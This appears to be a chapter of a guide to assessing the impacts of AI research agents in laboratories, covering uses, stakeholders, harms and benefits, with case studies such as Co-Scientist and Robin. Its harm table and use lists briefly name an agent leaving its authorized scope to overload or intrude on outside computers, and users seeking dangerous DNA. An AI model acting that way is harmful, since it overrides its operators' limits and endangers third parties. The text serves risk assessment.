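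Wu and colleagues report that nobody intervened in the earlier storage run except to replenish reagents. But one successful run can't show how often faults will require a person to step in. The assessor should ask for the fault log from every run, including abandoned ones.

The preprint does not describe a person approving procedures before the robot carries them out, or any screening of the DNA sequences that users request. Approving every step would be impractical, because the earlier run averaged about one step a minute for a week. A person could realistically approve each new procedure, each new reagent and every DNA sequence. The description should state which of these approvals exist and whether the harness enforces them.

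The description needs to state who can stop the system, from where, how quickly, and what happens to the samples. AutoDNA's Hardware Executor and Validator can pause an experiment when two users need the same instrument and resume it later, but an agent controls that pause, and the preprint mentions no emergency stop for people. A room full of robotic arms very probably has one, but the assessor should test it on site. It may halt the arms but leave a heater on, or stopping one user's experiment may ruin those of two others.

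### Four groups of uses

The second half of the description covers what people will do with the system, including things its builders would rather they didn't.

**Intended uses** are those the laboratory built and tested the system for. AutoDNA's include nucleic acid tests, DNA synthesis, cancer detection and data storage. Each entry should be specific enough for a reader to recognise when someone has gone beyond it. For example, "cancer research" is too broad because it covers almost anything, but "detect KRAS G13D in stored tumour samples, without returning results to patients" is specific enough.

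**Adjacent uses** apply the same system to another organism or question. A laboratory that has validated a test for a human virus might try it on a pig virus, or the lung team might use its agents to study scarring in the kidney. These uses are often worthwhile, but they are the most likely to be missed in an assessment because the work looks familiar and the old test results seem to apply. Wu and colleagues say they want to extend AutoDNA to biomaterials and to more users without expertise, so an assessor could list those two uses before considering more speculative ones.

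**Careless uses** have an acceptable purpose but lack a necessary precaution. Suppose a clinic adopts AutoDNA's test with its cut-off of 3,000, but the clinic's reagents glow more brightly than AutoDNA's. Healthy patients would test positive even though every agent had followed its instructions.

**Malicious uses** are intended to cause harm. Someone with a valid account might ask the system for DNA from a dangerous virus. Anyone with permission to edit the system's memory could alter a stored procedure to make a rival's experiments fail. Because assessments circulate widely, the main document should name the type of misuse and the permissions involved, while details that would help someone carry it out should go in a restricted annex.

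Some uses fit two groups. For example, using a research test to diagnose patients is an adjacent use if the hospital validates the test first, and a careless use if it doesn't. The most practical choice is to file such a case under the group whose safeguard would prevent the harm.

### Which uses are foreseeable

An assessor can't list every possible use, so a reasonable test is to include those that are within reach and that somebody has a reason to try. A use is within reach if a person likely to have access could do it with the listed permissions, plus anything the laboratory could buy or connect without a new approval. Evidence of a reason could be an advertisement, a stated plan, a precedent at a similar laboratory, or the time the use would save. A use that could kill people outside the laboratory should be included whenever it is within reach, since evidence that somebody wants to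 try it may arrive too late.

The clinic with the borrowed cut-off clearly belongs on the list of uses, because reusing a setting saves work and AutoDNA's builders want people without expertise to use it. The pig virus clearly belongs there too. The synthesis method in the preprint cannot make the DNA of a dangerous virus, but that use should be listed if the laboratory can add a better synthesizer or accept outside DNA without anyone's approval. Experiments on live mice should not be listed, because the robot has no access to mice.

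This test relies on the assessor's imagination, which is its weakness. It helps if the assessor goes through the permission list, asks who else might find each entry useful, and preferably puts the same question to someone who has never worked on the project. They will still miss some uses, so the laboratory should compare the list of uses with the system's logs every few months and treat any unlisted use as a reason to reopen the assessment.

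## Finding who is affected and listing the harms to them

The system description already contains most of what an assessor needs to identify stakeholders, meaning anyone who operates the system, benefits from it, is harmed by it or must answer for it. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) distinguishes active stakeholders, who specify, build or run an AI system, from passive ones, who feel its effects without contributing to it. In a laboratory, the active stakeholders are easy to find because they are already involved in the project. Passive stakeholders are harder to find, and *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that most AI risk frameworks largely overlook them.

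### Tracing the system to people

An assessor can find most passive stakeholders by identifying the sources of the data, the suppliers of the materials, the users of the results, and the third parties that the system's permissions reach.

The assessor should trace the lung team's data back beyond the public database where it was last stored, starting the list of affected people with those who donated the cells. Their relatives belong on the list too, since a genetic sequence reveals something about a whole family. The literature agents read studies based on health records, so the list should also include the patients in those records, who have probably never heard of the university. Some papers describe plants that a community uses as medicine, or samples from a small isolated population, and those communities have an interest in what the team does with the information.

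Tracing the materials identifies the companies that sell the drugs, the company that synthesizes any DNA the agents order, and the operator of the cloud laboratory if the team uses one. It also identifies animals. The lung team does no animal experiments, but the liquid in which laboratories grow human cells often contains serum from calf foetuses. Used plates and solvents go to cleaners and waste contractors, who may not know what an agent put in the plates.

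The results go to reviewers and other scientists, then perhaps to a company that tests the best candidates in mice, and eventually to patients in a trial. A faster screen could lead the company to use more mice, or fewer if it removes bad candidates early. The assessor should ask the company which it expects.

For each permission the agents have, the assessor asks who owns what it gives access to. The literature agents send requests to publishers' servers, the purchasing tool sends orders to a supplier's staff, and three other groups may have booked the same robot. An agent with open internet access might overload or break into computers belonging to people who have nothing to do with the project.

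These chains have no natural end. A workable rule is to keep a group on the list if some decision about the system would change what happens to that group. People who live beside a laboratory that handles live pathogens clearly qualify because the choice of containment affects them. The lung team's neighbours might qualify only because of the flammable solvents.

### The classification in *Risks of AI scientists*

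After identifying who is exposed, the assessor works out what could happen to them. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) classifies the dangers of AI systems that do research in three ways.

- **User intent.** A user may ask for something harmful outright, or split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Harm can also be an unintended consequence of a legitimate task.
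- **Scientific domain.** The risk may be chemical, biological, radiological, physical (a robot hits someone), informational (patient data leaks), or tied to an emerging technology.
- **Affected environment.** The harm may fall on the natural environment, on human health, or on society and the economy.

Each event is labelled by intent, scientific domain and type of harm. Tang and colleagues give the example of an AI scientist that follows all the correct steps of a synthesis and still produces a toxic gas. That event would be labelled unintended, chemical and a danger to human health. The categories overlap, so some events get more than one label of the same kind.

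Three kinds of intent, six domains and three environments give 54 combinations to check. The assessor can dismiss most of them in a few seconds, but checking them all is worthwhile because it can reveal harms the assessor might otherwise miss, such as an informational harm from a system that everyone thinks of as a chemistry robot. The categories are based on reasoning rather than accident counts, so they don't show which combinations are common.

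The classification is weak for impact assessment because it groups patients, technicians and passers-by together under "human health" and has no place for benefits. An assessor can fix both problems by replacing the affected environment with named groups of people, using intent and domain to describe how harm reaches them, and adding columns for severity, reversibility and who benefits.

### The harm table

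Vei and colleagues recommend ranking harms by severity instead of giving them numerical scores, because the numbers are often arbitrary. They cite evidence that curators of a database of AI incidents gave different severity ratings to the same incident. For a laboratory, four ranks are probably enough: inconvenience, loss (of money, work, privacy or opportunity), injury and death. Each is worse than the one before, but the ranks don't show how much worse, so the assessor can't average them or multiply them by other numbers.

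The lung team's table might look like this if the team uses a cloud laboratory and has a purchasing tool. Each row gives the worst credible outcome.

| Who | Harm | Route | Severity | Reversible? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell donors and relatives | Somebody identifies them | An agent sends genetic data to an outside service | Loss | No, copies remain | The team, future patients |
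| Source communities | Others profit from their samples or knowledge | Agents find and combine published data | Loss | Partly, by sharing the profits | The team, a drug company |
| Laboratory staff | Burns, cuts or poisoning | The robot moves unexpectedly or mixes the wrong chemicals | Injury | Not always | The team, which works faster |
| Technicians | Fewer jobs or worse ones | The robot takes over skilled work | Loss | Partly, by retraining | The employer |
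| Trainees | They never learn to judge an experiment | Agents do the practice work | Loss | Slowly | The scientist in charge |
| Other scientists and reviewers | Months of wasted work | A false finding or a flood of papers | Loss | Partly, by retraction | The team, which publishes more |
| Patients in a later trial | A toxic or useless drug | An error survives until the trial | Death | No | Future patients, a drug company |
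| Suppliers and cloud laboratory | Broken equipment, unwanted orders | Wrong commands or purchases | Loss | Mostly, by repair or refund | The team |
| Owners of outside computers | Overload or intrusion | An agent leaves its authorized scope | Loss | Partly | Nobody |
| Animals | Pain and death | More candidates reach animal tests | Death | No | Future patients |
| The public | Fire or illness | An accident or deliberate misuse | Death | No | Future patients |
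| People near power stations and waste sites | Pollution | Computing, plastic and solvents | Injury | Slowly | The team |

The last column shows where one group bears the harm and another gets the benefit. For example, a scientist who saves a year by giving agents the work that trainees would have practiced on doesn't bear the harm to a trainee who misses that practice. These rows are worth discussing with the group that is harmed, even if the severity is low.

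The table has no column for likelihood, because estimating likelihood takes evidence about errors, misuse and loss of control. An assessor who guesses without that evidence will be tempted to delete the rows that seem improbable. The four ranks work badly for animals, since they give the death of a mouse the same rank as the death of a patient. An assessor who disagrees with this should rank harms to animals separately and say so in the assessment.

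### Privacy and consent

A consent form describes what will happen to people's samples and data, and agents make it harder to keep to that description. The lung team's donors may have agreed to a study of scarring in the lung. If the planner moves on to the kidney, somebody has to check whether the consent covers the new work, and the planner may not flag the need for a check.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* that agents often need to share sensitive patient data with one another, which gives attackers more places to steal it and makes the system harder to audit. They also warn that consent means less if patients don't understand how much the agents influence decisions. Their review covers 21 articles about healthcare, eight of which are also reviews, so it's better evidence of what worries people than of how often data leaks.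 Removing names helps, but an agent that can search other databases might still identify a donor from their age, rare disease and hospital.

### A study in which agents recruited people

In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first experiment with human participants that an AI system conducted from start to finish. More than 50 agents, running on models from five companies, produced three psychology studies about visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. The agents formed the hypotheses, calculated how many participants they needed, and wrote the code to set up the first study on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online research. They then analysed the data and wrote three papers. Of the 288 people recruited, 277 provided usable data.

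People controlled most of what affected the participants. The researchers chose the two tasks and the questionnaire in advance, and Bellberry, an Australian research ethics committee, approved the studies. A person then checked the recruitment settings and launched the study, and two experimenters monitored participants' messages throughout data collection. The online platforms removed identifying details, so the agents never had access to them.

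This seems adequate for a study in which people looked at shapes on a screen, but the team chose to include the launch check. The software could have published the study with a single call to Prolific. Wehr and colleagues describe the manual step as technically unnecessary, so another group using the same software could leave it out.

The participants received an information sheet and a consent form online. Wehr and colleagues don't report whether either document mentioned that agents had designed the research, which some people would want to know before agreeing. The agents used the participants' answers for all three studies, although the second and third had their own hypotheses. The agents calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, more than twice as many as it had.

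Explore Science, the company that owns the system, funded the work and employs several of its authors. No independent observer has confirmed how well the oversight worked, and a low-risk online task is a weak test of it. A drug trial with the same arrangement would need at least a doctor who could stop it.

### Unequal access to the benefits

Wehr and colleagues argue that cheap agents could help researchers in poorer countries and institutions. But while computing cost about $114 per study on average, paying the participants cost about $4,500, so a university that couldn't afford the experiment before probably still can't. The gap between computing and other costs would be wider for a laboratory that also has to buy a robot and human cells.

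Patients may not benefit equally either. If the lung team's cells come mostly from donors of one ancestry, the agents could select a drug that works less well for patients of other ancestries, and the team's experiments on those cells would not reveal the problem. The assessor should record whose cells the team used and which patients are likely to be able to get the drug, since a treatment that only rich countries can buy is a smaller benefit than the team probably claimed in its grant application.

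### Jobs and practical skill

Tang and colleagues include job displacement among the possible socioeconomic harms of AI scientists. Its extent in laboratories is hard to predict. The lung team's technician might refill the robot instead of pipetting, much like the people who restock AutoDNA. The technician is the best person to ask whether this is a harm, which depends on the pay, the hours and how dull the new work is.

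Loss of skill is a more serious safety problem. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight" because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread, while their successors may have to supervise agents without having built the underlying skills. Xie and colleagues add that clinicians may defer to agents that agree with one another and sound confident.

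Handing a skill to a machine is riskier when people need that skill to catch the machine's mistakes. Kantor's article is an opinion piece without data, and it's fair to object that people have handed skills to machines for centuries without much harm. Few scientists can still do long division quickly, for example, but nobody relies on their long division to catch a faulty calculator. The lung team does rely on its scientist to notice when a plate looks wrong, and people mostly learn to notice that by spoiling some plates of their own. If a safeguard depends on a skill, the assessor should find out who in the laboratory will have that skill in ten years.

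### Unclear responsibility

Suppose the analysis agent uses an old plate map and a postdoc approves the next round because the summary looks fine. Xie and colleagues cite research on human-AI teams in which people tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got credit for successes. The postdoc would then take the blame for an error in a message between agents, even though she never saw the message.

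A patient injured by a drug the agents helped develop might find nobody to hold to account, because the university could blame the company that sold the harness, which could blame the developer of the language model. Authorship offers only limited protection. Wehr and colleagues note that publishers require identifiable human authors who answer for a paper, but also that accountability can be superficial. Naming an author helps little if that person has only skimmed what the agents did. The simplest remedy at this stage is to write beside each row of the harm table who would have to put things right.

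### Energy and waste

Wehr and colleagues call the energy use and carbon footprint of systems like theirs "non-trivial", but nobody has yet compared that footprint with the footprint of people doing the same work. Their system used an average of 32.5 million tokens per study, about half of them for data analysis, where use varied widely between studies. Converting tokens into electricity use requires information about the models and data centres, so the assessor should ask the vendors for energy figures and record token counts until they answer.

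*The AI risk repository*, a database and taxonomy of AI risks, is useful for finding harms that an assessor has missed. Its examples of environmental harm are the energy consumption of data centres and the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware. A laboratory has to add its own plastic, solvents and biological waste. Tang and colleagues warn that agents can get stuck repeating a failing attempt. On a computer this wastes electricity, but in the lung team's laboratory it would also use up plates and donated cells. A robot may well need less material per experiment than a person and still produce more waste in total because it runs many more experiments, so the fairest measure is waste per question answered.

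### Asking the people affected

If an assessor fills in the whole table alone, the donors' row will contain what the assessor thinks donors mind. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews, and reports a disconnect between the involvement that guidance recommends and what companies do.

Interviews are the best way to learn about harms the assessor hasn't thought of. A technician might mention, for example, that the robot sometimes starts while she is reaching for a plate. But interviews miss people who are hard to find or don't want to talk. The lung team can't contact anonymous donors, so the assessor would have to speak to a patients' group instead, whose members may want a treatment badly enough to play down the risks. A few interviews also can't show how common a worry is.

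A panel can give a better idea of that. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) describes a survey version. Laypeople read short scenarios about harms from AI and proposed what particular people or organizations should do, and in a second survey laypeople ranked the proposals. However, a panel mostly considers what the organizers show it. Tantalaki and colleagues asked 251 students, mostly from technical subjects, to read scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring and choose up to two harms from a list. In one scenario, 80% chose damage to the patient's health, which an assessor could have guessed. The researchers had left broad social harms off the list, so nobody could choose environmental damage. The students were also standing in for patients, developers and hospitals.

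A language model can produce a long list of stakeholders in seconds. GPT-4 gave Tantalaki and colleagues so many that they kept only four for each field. For diagnosis, these were patients, marginalized patient groups, developers and healthcare institutions, so nurses and families had no separate entry. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) goes further and has agents discuss risks while playing different stakeholders, including procurement teams, judges and journalists. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) finds that a model's judgement changes with the role it plays, but leaves feedback from real stakeholders to future work. The views a model expresses when playing a cell donor may therefore have little in common with what donors think.

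Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested whether a language model helps groups brainstorm an AI system's risks in person. They put 54 participants in ten workshops, five with an AI tool and five without. For a companion chatbot, teams with the tool listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80, and judges rated the risks from teams with the tool as more plausible and more severe. For a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, the numbers were 46 and 42, with little difference in quality. The risks people thought of were more systemic and longer-term, while the tool's mostly concerned the model's capabilities. One participant said the team became less critical of the tool when time was short.

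Agents in a laboratory are more like the kidney system than the chatbot, so an assessor should expect only modest help from a language model. But the result isn't conclusive, because the judges worked in law or AI engineering and may not have recognized a good point about transplants. It makes sense for the team to write its own list before asking a model what is missing, then show both lists to the people named on them.

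How much say those people get should depend on what they stand to lose. *Reality Check* (2025) describes an Alan Turing Institute workbook that starts with the groups most likely to be harmed and sets out levels of involvement, from informing or consulting people to making them partners or giving them power over decisions. The lung team could inform its neighbours, consult a patients' group and make the technicians partners in deciding when the robot may move. A veterinarian or an animal-care committee would have to represent the animals. If a donor representative ranks a privacy leak above an injury and the scientist ranks it below, the table should show both rankings and who gave them.

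## Estimating the benefits

The last column of the harm table lists who gains from the lung team's system, but not how much they gain or how likely the gain is. Grant applications tend to be just as vague. A promise to "accelerate the search for treatments" has no amount, probability or date, so nobody can weigh it against a fire or a leak of donors' data.

### Stating a benefit

Readers can weigh a benefit if they know the outcome, who would get it, how likely it is, how soon it would come, and what it is compared with. For the lung team, the statement might be, "There is about a 1% chance that a drug that slows lung scarring will reach patients six months earlier than if a postdoc had picked the candidates by hand." A critic can then say which part looks wrong and why.

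The parts can also be multiplied to estimate the expected benefit. Suppose the drug would spare 2,000 patients a year from severe scarring, and the agents have a 1% chance of making it available half a year sooner. The expected benefit is then 2,000 patients × half a year × 1%, or 10 patients. If nobody would have found the drug without the agents, and doctors would use it for ten years before something better replaced it, the expected benefit is 2,000 × 10 × 1%, or 200 patients. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system.

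These numbers are all invented, and a real assessor's numbers will mostly be guesses too. It helps to give a range and name whoever made the guess. If there is no basis for even a range, the assessor can state a more immediate, measurable benefit, such as the number of drugs screened per month. Some benefits don't involve patients. AutoDNA, for example, didn't need a clinical trial to show that it had recovered its stored data exactly.

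### The stages of evidence

A drug has to pass a series of tests before it helps anyone, and a good result at one stage often fails to carry over to the next.

| Stage | What a good result shows | What remains unknown | Results that have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | The idea fits published knowledge | Whether it is true | Most of what agents propose |
| Molecules in a tube | The molecule binds to its target | Whether binding has any useful effect | Virtual Lab's nanobodies |
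| Cells in a dish | The drug changes the cells as hoped | Whether a safe dose would do so in a body | Co-Scientist's leukaemia drug, Robin's eye drug |
| Organoids (small lumps of tissue grown from human cells) | The effect holds among several cell types | What the rest of the body does to the drug, and the reverse | Co-Scientist's liver drugs |
| Live animals | The drug works in a whole body | Whether people respond like the animals | None of these |
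| Small clinical trials | People tolerate the drug, and some may improve | Whether it beats existing treatment | None of these |
| Large clinical trials | Patients do better with it than without it | Rare side effects, and who can afford it | None of these |

If doctors already prescribe a drug for another disease, there is evidence from people about its safety, even if the evidence that it treats the new disease comes only from cell experiments. Such a drug may reach a trial sooner. The assessor should record the stage of evidence for safety and for effectiveness separately, because calling the drug "already approved" can easily make a cell experiment seem like stronger evidence than it is.

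Results can also move backwards. A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory for new materials, had to correct its published claims.

### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

Co-Scientist is Google's multi-agent system for generating scientific hypotheses. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent breaks the goal into steps and assigns them to six specialists, which can work in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes their jobs:

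1. The generation agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature and data.
2. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system doesn't spend all its effort on variations of one idea.
3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs and simulated scientists debate which is better.
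5. The evolution agent refines and combines the hypotheses that rank highest, and the results go back into the tournament.
6. The meta-review agent looks for lessons across the debates, feeds them back to the system, and writes the final proposal.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. Under the standard formula, a hypothesis rated A should beat one rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If it wins, its rating rises a little, and if it loses, its rating falls by about three times as much, because the loss was less expected. After enough debates, the ratings rank all the hypotheses without anyone scoring each one on an absolute scale.

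Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo, its program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. The comparison makes Co-Scientist's tournament seem more reliable than it is, because the rules of Go determine who wins a game, whereas a language model decides who wins a debate about liver disease. A false hypothesis can be rated above its rivals if it is more persuasive. Google DeepMind reports that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses. The system does this by checking them against papers and databases, so it can catch claims that contradict the literature but cannot catch errors in the literature itself.

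Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026), a short summary of a report in The Decoder, describes a newer version of the system that also plans experiments, operates laboratory equipment and writes papers. The biomedical results below come from the earlier version, which proposed ideas for people to test.

### The leukaemia test

*Nature* published the main Co-Scientist paper on May 19, 2026, alongside the paper on Robin. In one test, Co-Scientist searched for drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. According to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026), the system nominated the compound KIRA6 without further human input. Nobody had tried KIRA6 against this cancer. It killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than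 those that harmed healthy control cells.

"Up to" 18 means that 18 is the best case, and a difference between two kinds of cells in a dish is only an early indication of a safe dose. KIRA6 is a research compound that no regulator has approved as a medicine, so it lacks the head start an existing drug would have. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, notes that the suggested treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

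The strength of this result depends heavily on how many other compounds the researchers tried. laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios* reports that some of the suggested compounds were active in cell lines, so the rest were either inactive or untested. Neither laSexta nor Clinical Laboratory International gives the counts. One success in three attempts would be remarkable, but one in three hundred might be no better than choosing cancer drugs at random. Anyone who wants to use this result to predict the lung team's success rate needs four numbers: how many candidates the system proposed, how many somebody selected, how many the laboratory tested, and how many worked. They also need to know who selected the candidates, because an oncologist who picked five promising names from a long list would deserve some of the credit for a good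 success rate.

### The liver fibrosis test

The liver experiment is easier to judge because its counts are public. Liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, contributes to about a million deaths a year worldwide. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which are chemical changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence, might cause fibrosis. The scientists had therefore narrowed the search to one kind of biology before the system proposed anything.

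Co-Scientist suggested blocking three targets to reduce liver scarring. The team tested them with five drugs, one each for two of the targets and three for the last. Four of the drugs prevented scarring in liver organoids without poisoning the cells, which confirmed two of the three targets. The fifth drug didn't reduce scarring and was toxic. For comparison, co-author Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two other targets from the literature, and neither of the drugs aimed at them worked.

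The difference between two successes out of three and none out of two could easily be luck, because so few targets were tested. Suppose exactly two of the five targets were going to work, and three were assigned at random to Co-Scientist and two to the scientist. Both working targets would be Co-Scientist's in three of the ten equally likely combinations, so it would do this well 30% of the time even with no skill. The human side of the comparison was also a single person, who was one of the authors.

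Drugs that block Peltz's first target, a protein called EZH2, had reduced liver scarring in two earlier mouse studies, but the one tested in the organoids had no effect. Either the mouse or the organoid results must therefore be misleading. Guan and colleagues distrust animal models of this disease because of differences between species. They may well be right, but only a trial in patients would settle the question.

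An assessor should also check exactly what the experiment measured. The team added each drug at the same time as the substance that triggers scarring, so the experiment shows that the drugs prevent new scars, but patients usually already have scars when they first see a doctor. The most striking number in the paper is a 91% reduction for vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, but it refers to changes in how DNA is packed inside cells and shouldn't be quoted as a reduction in scarring. Because vorinostat is approved, doctors know its side effects, but it is unclear whether someone with a slow liver disease would accept them for years.

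A fair entry for the benefits table would be "Two new kinds of drug to consider for liver scarring that prevented it in organoids, compared with three kinds already known to do so." Guan and colleagues tested those three as well, and all of them worked. They also point out that many drugs with promising laboratory results for this disease later failed in trials.

### The antimicrobial resistance test

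The third test was about bacterial genetics, not a drug. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can help spread antibiotic resistance. They had wondered for years how one family of these elements gets into so many different species, and by the time Google approached them, they had found the answer in the laboratory but hadn't published it. They gave Co-Scientist the question without the answer. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes Penadés as saying that the system had to be given questions his group had already explored.

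In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) tested Co-Scientist on a question their team had already answered, keeping the answer hidden from the system. They chose this design because a new hypothesis can take decades to validate, whereas they could check its answer to this question at once. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's finding that certain genetic elements borrow tails from various viruses that infect bacteria and use them to enter new hosts.

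Penadés has acknowledged that all the pieces of the answer were already in print in different places. The researchers had given the system their 2023 paper, which showed that the elements take tails from viruses. At the time, they assumed that an element could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell, but they later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the answer quickly because it didn't start from that assumption.

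Recording the benefit as "years of work done in days" would be wrong, because most of those years went into experiments that confirmed the answer, and Co-Scientist did none of them. If the team hadn't already known the answer, it would have received five hypotheses and a reason to start with the first. That would have been useful and might have saved a year or two of looking in the wrong place, but nobody can know.

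The matching hypothesis has no counterfactual benefit because the team had already found it, so any gain comes from the other four. In an interview quoted by the microbiology blog *ay ay ay ai*, Penadés says that all four made sense and that his group had never considered one of them and is now pursuing it. In the benefits table, this counts as five hypotheses proposed, one already confirmed by people, and one new idea under study.

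### Robin and the Virtual Lab

Robin is a multi-agent system from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses laboratory data. People carry out the experiments in between. The developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. After a first round of tests, it proposed ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Clinical Laboratory International reports that cells treated with ripasudil cleared 1.89 times as much debris as untreated cells, and that the drug did better than an earlier candidate. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug affected. The measurements showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1,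 a gene already linked to the disease.

Ripasudil's existing use in Japan is an advantage, partly because the drug is already given in the eye. But the evidence so far comes from cells in a dish, and no one has tested the effect on patients' sight. As with KIRA6, the press accounts name the successful drug but omit how many drugs the team tried.

Robin's developers also estimate that a discovery cycle would take people 872 to 937 hours of mental work, and that Robin cuts this to less than two. Those hours are more than five months of work for one person at 40 hours a week. The baseline is an estimate rather than a measurement of how long a team of scientists took on the same problem. It also excludes the days people spent growing cells and running the tests, because Robin doesn't shorten those.

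Stanford's Virtual Lab was used to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, intended to attach to newer variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. A lead agent held meetings with specialist agents and a critic, while a human researcher set the agenda and gave feedback. The agents chose to modify four existing nanobodies and assembled a chain of design software to do it. The developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the process produced 92 designs for laboratory testing, and that two of them bound better to a recent variant while still binding well to the original virus.

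The success rates of two in 92 and two in three aren't comparable, because making and testing a batch of nanobodies is fairly cheap and a laboratory can afford many failures. More importantly, a nanobody can bind firmly to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells, and even one that blocked infection in a dish would still be several stages short of a treatment.

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote the commentary published with the Co-Scientist and Robin papers, observes that the papers' confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine known facts. A cure found this way helps patients as much as any other. But relying on known facts affects the estimate of what would have happened without the AI systems, because if all the facts are already published, another group could combine them next year.

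### A cheaper protein

The GPT-5 protein campaign by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks avoids most of these difficulties because its outcome was a price, and no trial is needed to tell whether a lower price is useful. After more than 36,000 reactions, the companies reported a mixture that made the protein for about 40% less per gram than the best published result.

The 40% cost reduction is measured against a published result from a group with its own budget and equipment, and few groups can run 36,000 reactions. The comparison therefore mixes two changes, a language model choosing the experiments and a robot doing far more of them than usual. To separate their effects, an ordinary optimisation program, which picks each new mixture by a statistical rule, would have to be tested with the same robot and the same number of plates. If that program also cut the cost by 40%, a laboratory could get most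 of the benefit without an agent or its risks. If it cut the cost by only 10%, the case for GPT-5 would be strong.

The campaign also used a single fluorescent protein, chosen largely because its glow makes it easy to measure. A laboratory working with a human protein that is harder to make may save less, or nothing. The 40% saving also excludes the cost of finding the recipe. A laboratory that spends $10,000 a year on reaction mixtures would save $4,000, which wouldn't pay for many rounds on a robot, while a company that spends $10 million might recover the cost of finding the recipe within months. OpenAI and Ginkgo both sell what the experiment demonstrated, so an independent repeat would be very valuable.

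### The enzyme dispute

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its main component is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they picked out 3,500, which were later narrowed to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Similar repeats are a feature of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's main gene-editing tools. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement.

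A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he worries Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV notes that no established evidence shows Anthropic used Mestre's work.

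Estimating the benefit requires estimating when the world would have learned of this system without Claude's work. If the Copenhagen group would have published next spring, the agents brought the news forward by about half a year. Most of the argument has been about credit, but this estimate is the same whether Claude deserves full credit for reaching the result on its own or the group deserves it all for being first. Other laboratories can't use unpublished results, so calling the system "already known" understates the benefit, while calling it "discovered" overstates it.

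Whether Claude found the pattern without help matters for a different estimate, the benefit of using the same method elsewhere. If it did, the method may find other systems that nobody is studying, and those would have a much larger counterfactual benefit. If Mestre's material influenced the result, the search is poor evidence of what agents can do elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, particularly since Anthropic's report doesn't give the exact prompts. In Imperial's test, Co-Scientist also reproduced an unpublished finding, but the scientists had chosen in advance what to supply and what to withhold, so people could read the match as evidence of ability.

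The benefit is still small and uncertain. Nobody knows what the system does in nature or has shown that it can edit a gene, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the repeats beside it.

The lung team can avoid similar confusion fairly easily by asking three or four specialists what they expect to see published in the next year, and by recording every document and prompt the agents received. The assessment can then report who should get credit separately from what changed because the agents existed.

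### What delay costs

People who want research to move faster often argue that patients may die while an assessment is under way, and the argument is a serious one. Liver scarring kills about a million people a year. If a drug would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month's delay in its arrival would mean over 8,000 more deaths. If a project had only a 1% chance of producing that drug, delaying the project by a month would still mean about 83 more deaths on average. These deaths appear in no incident report, and nobody will blame the committee that caused them. A committee that counts only the harms of going ahead will therefore be too cautious, perhaps by a wide margin.

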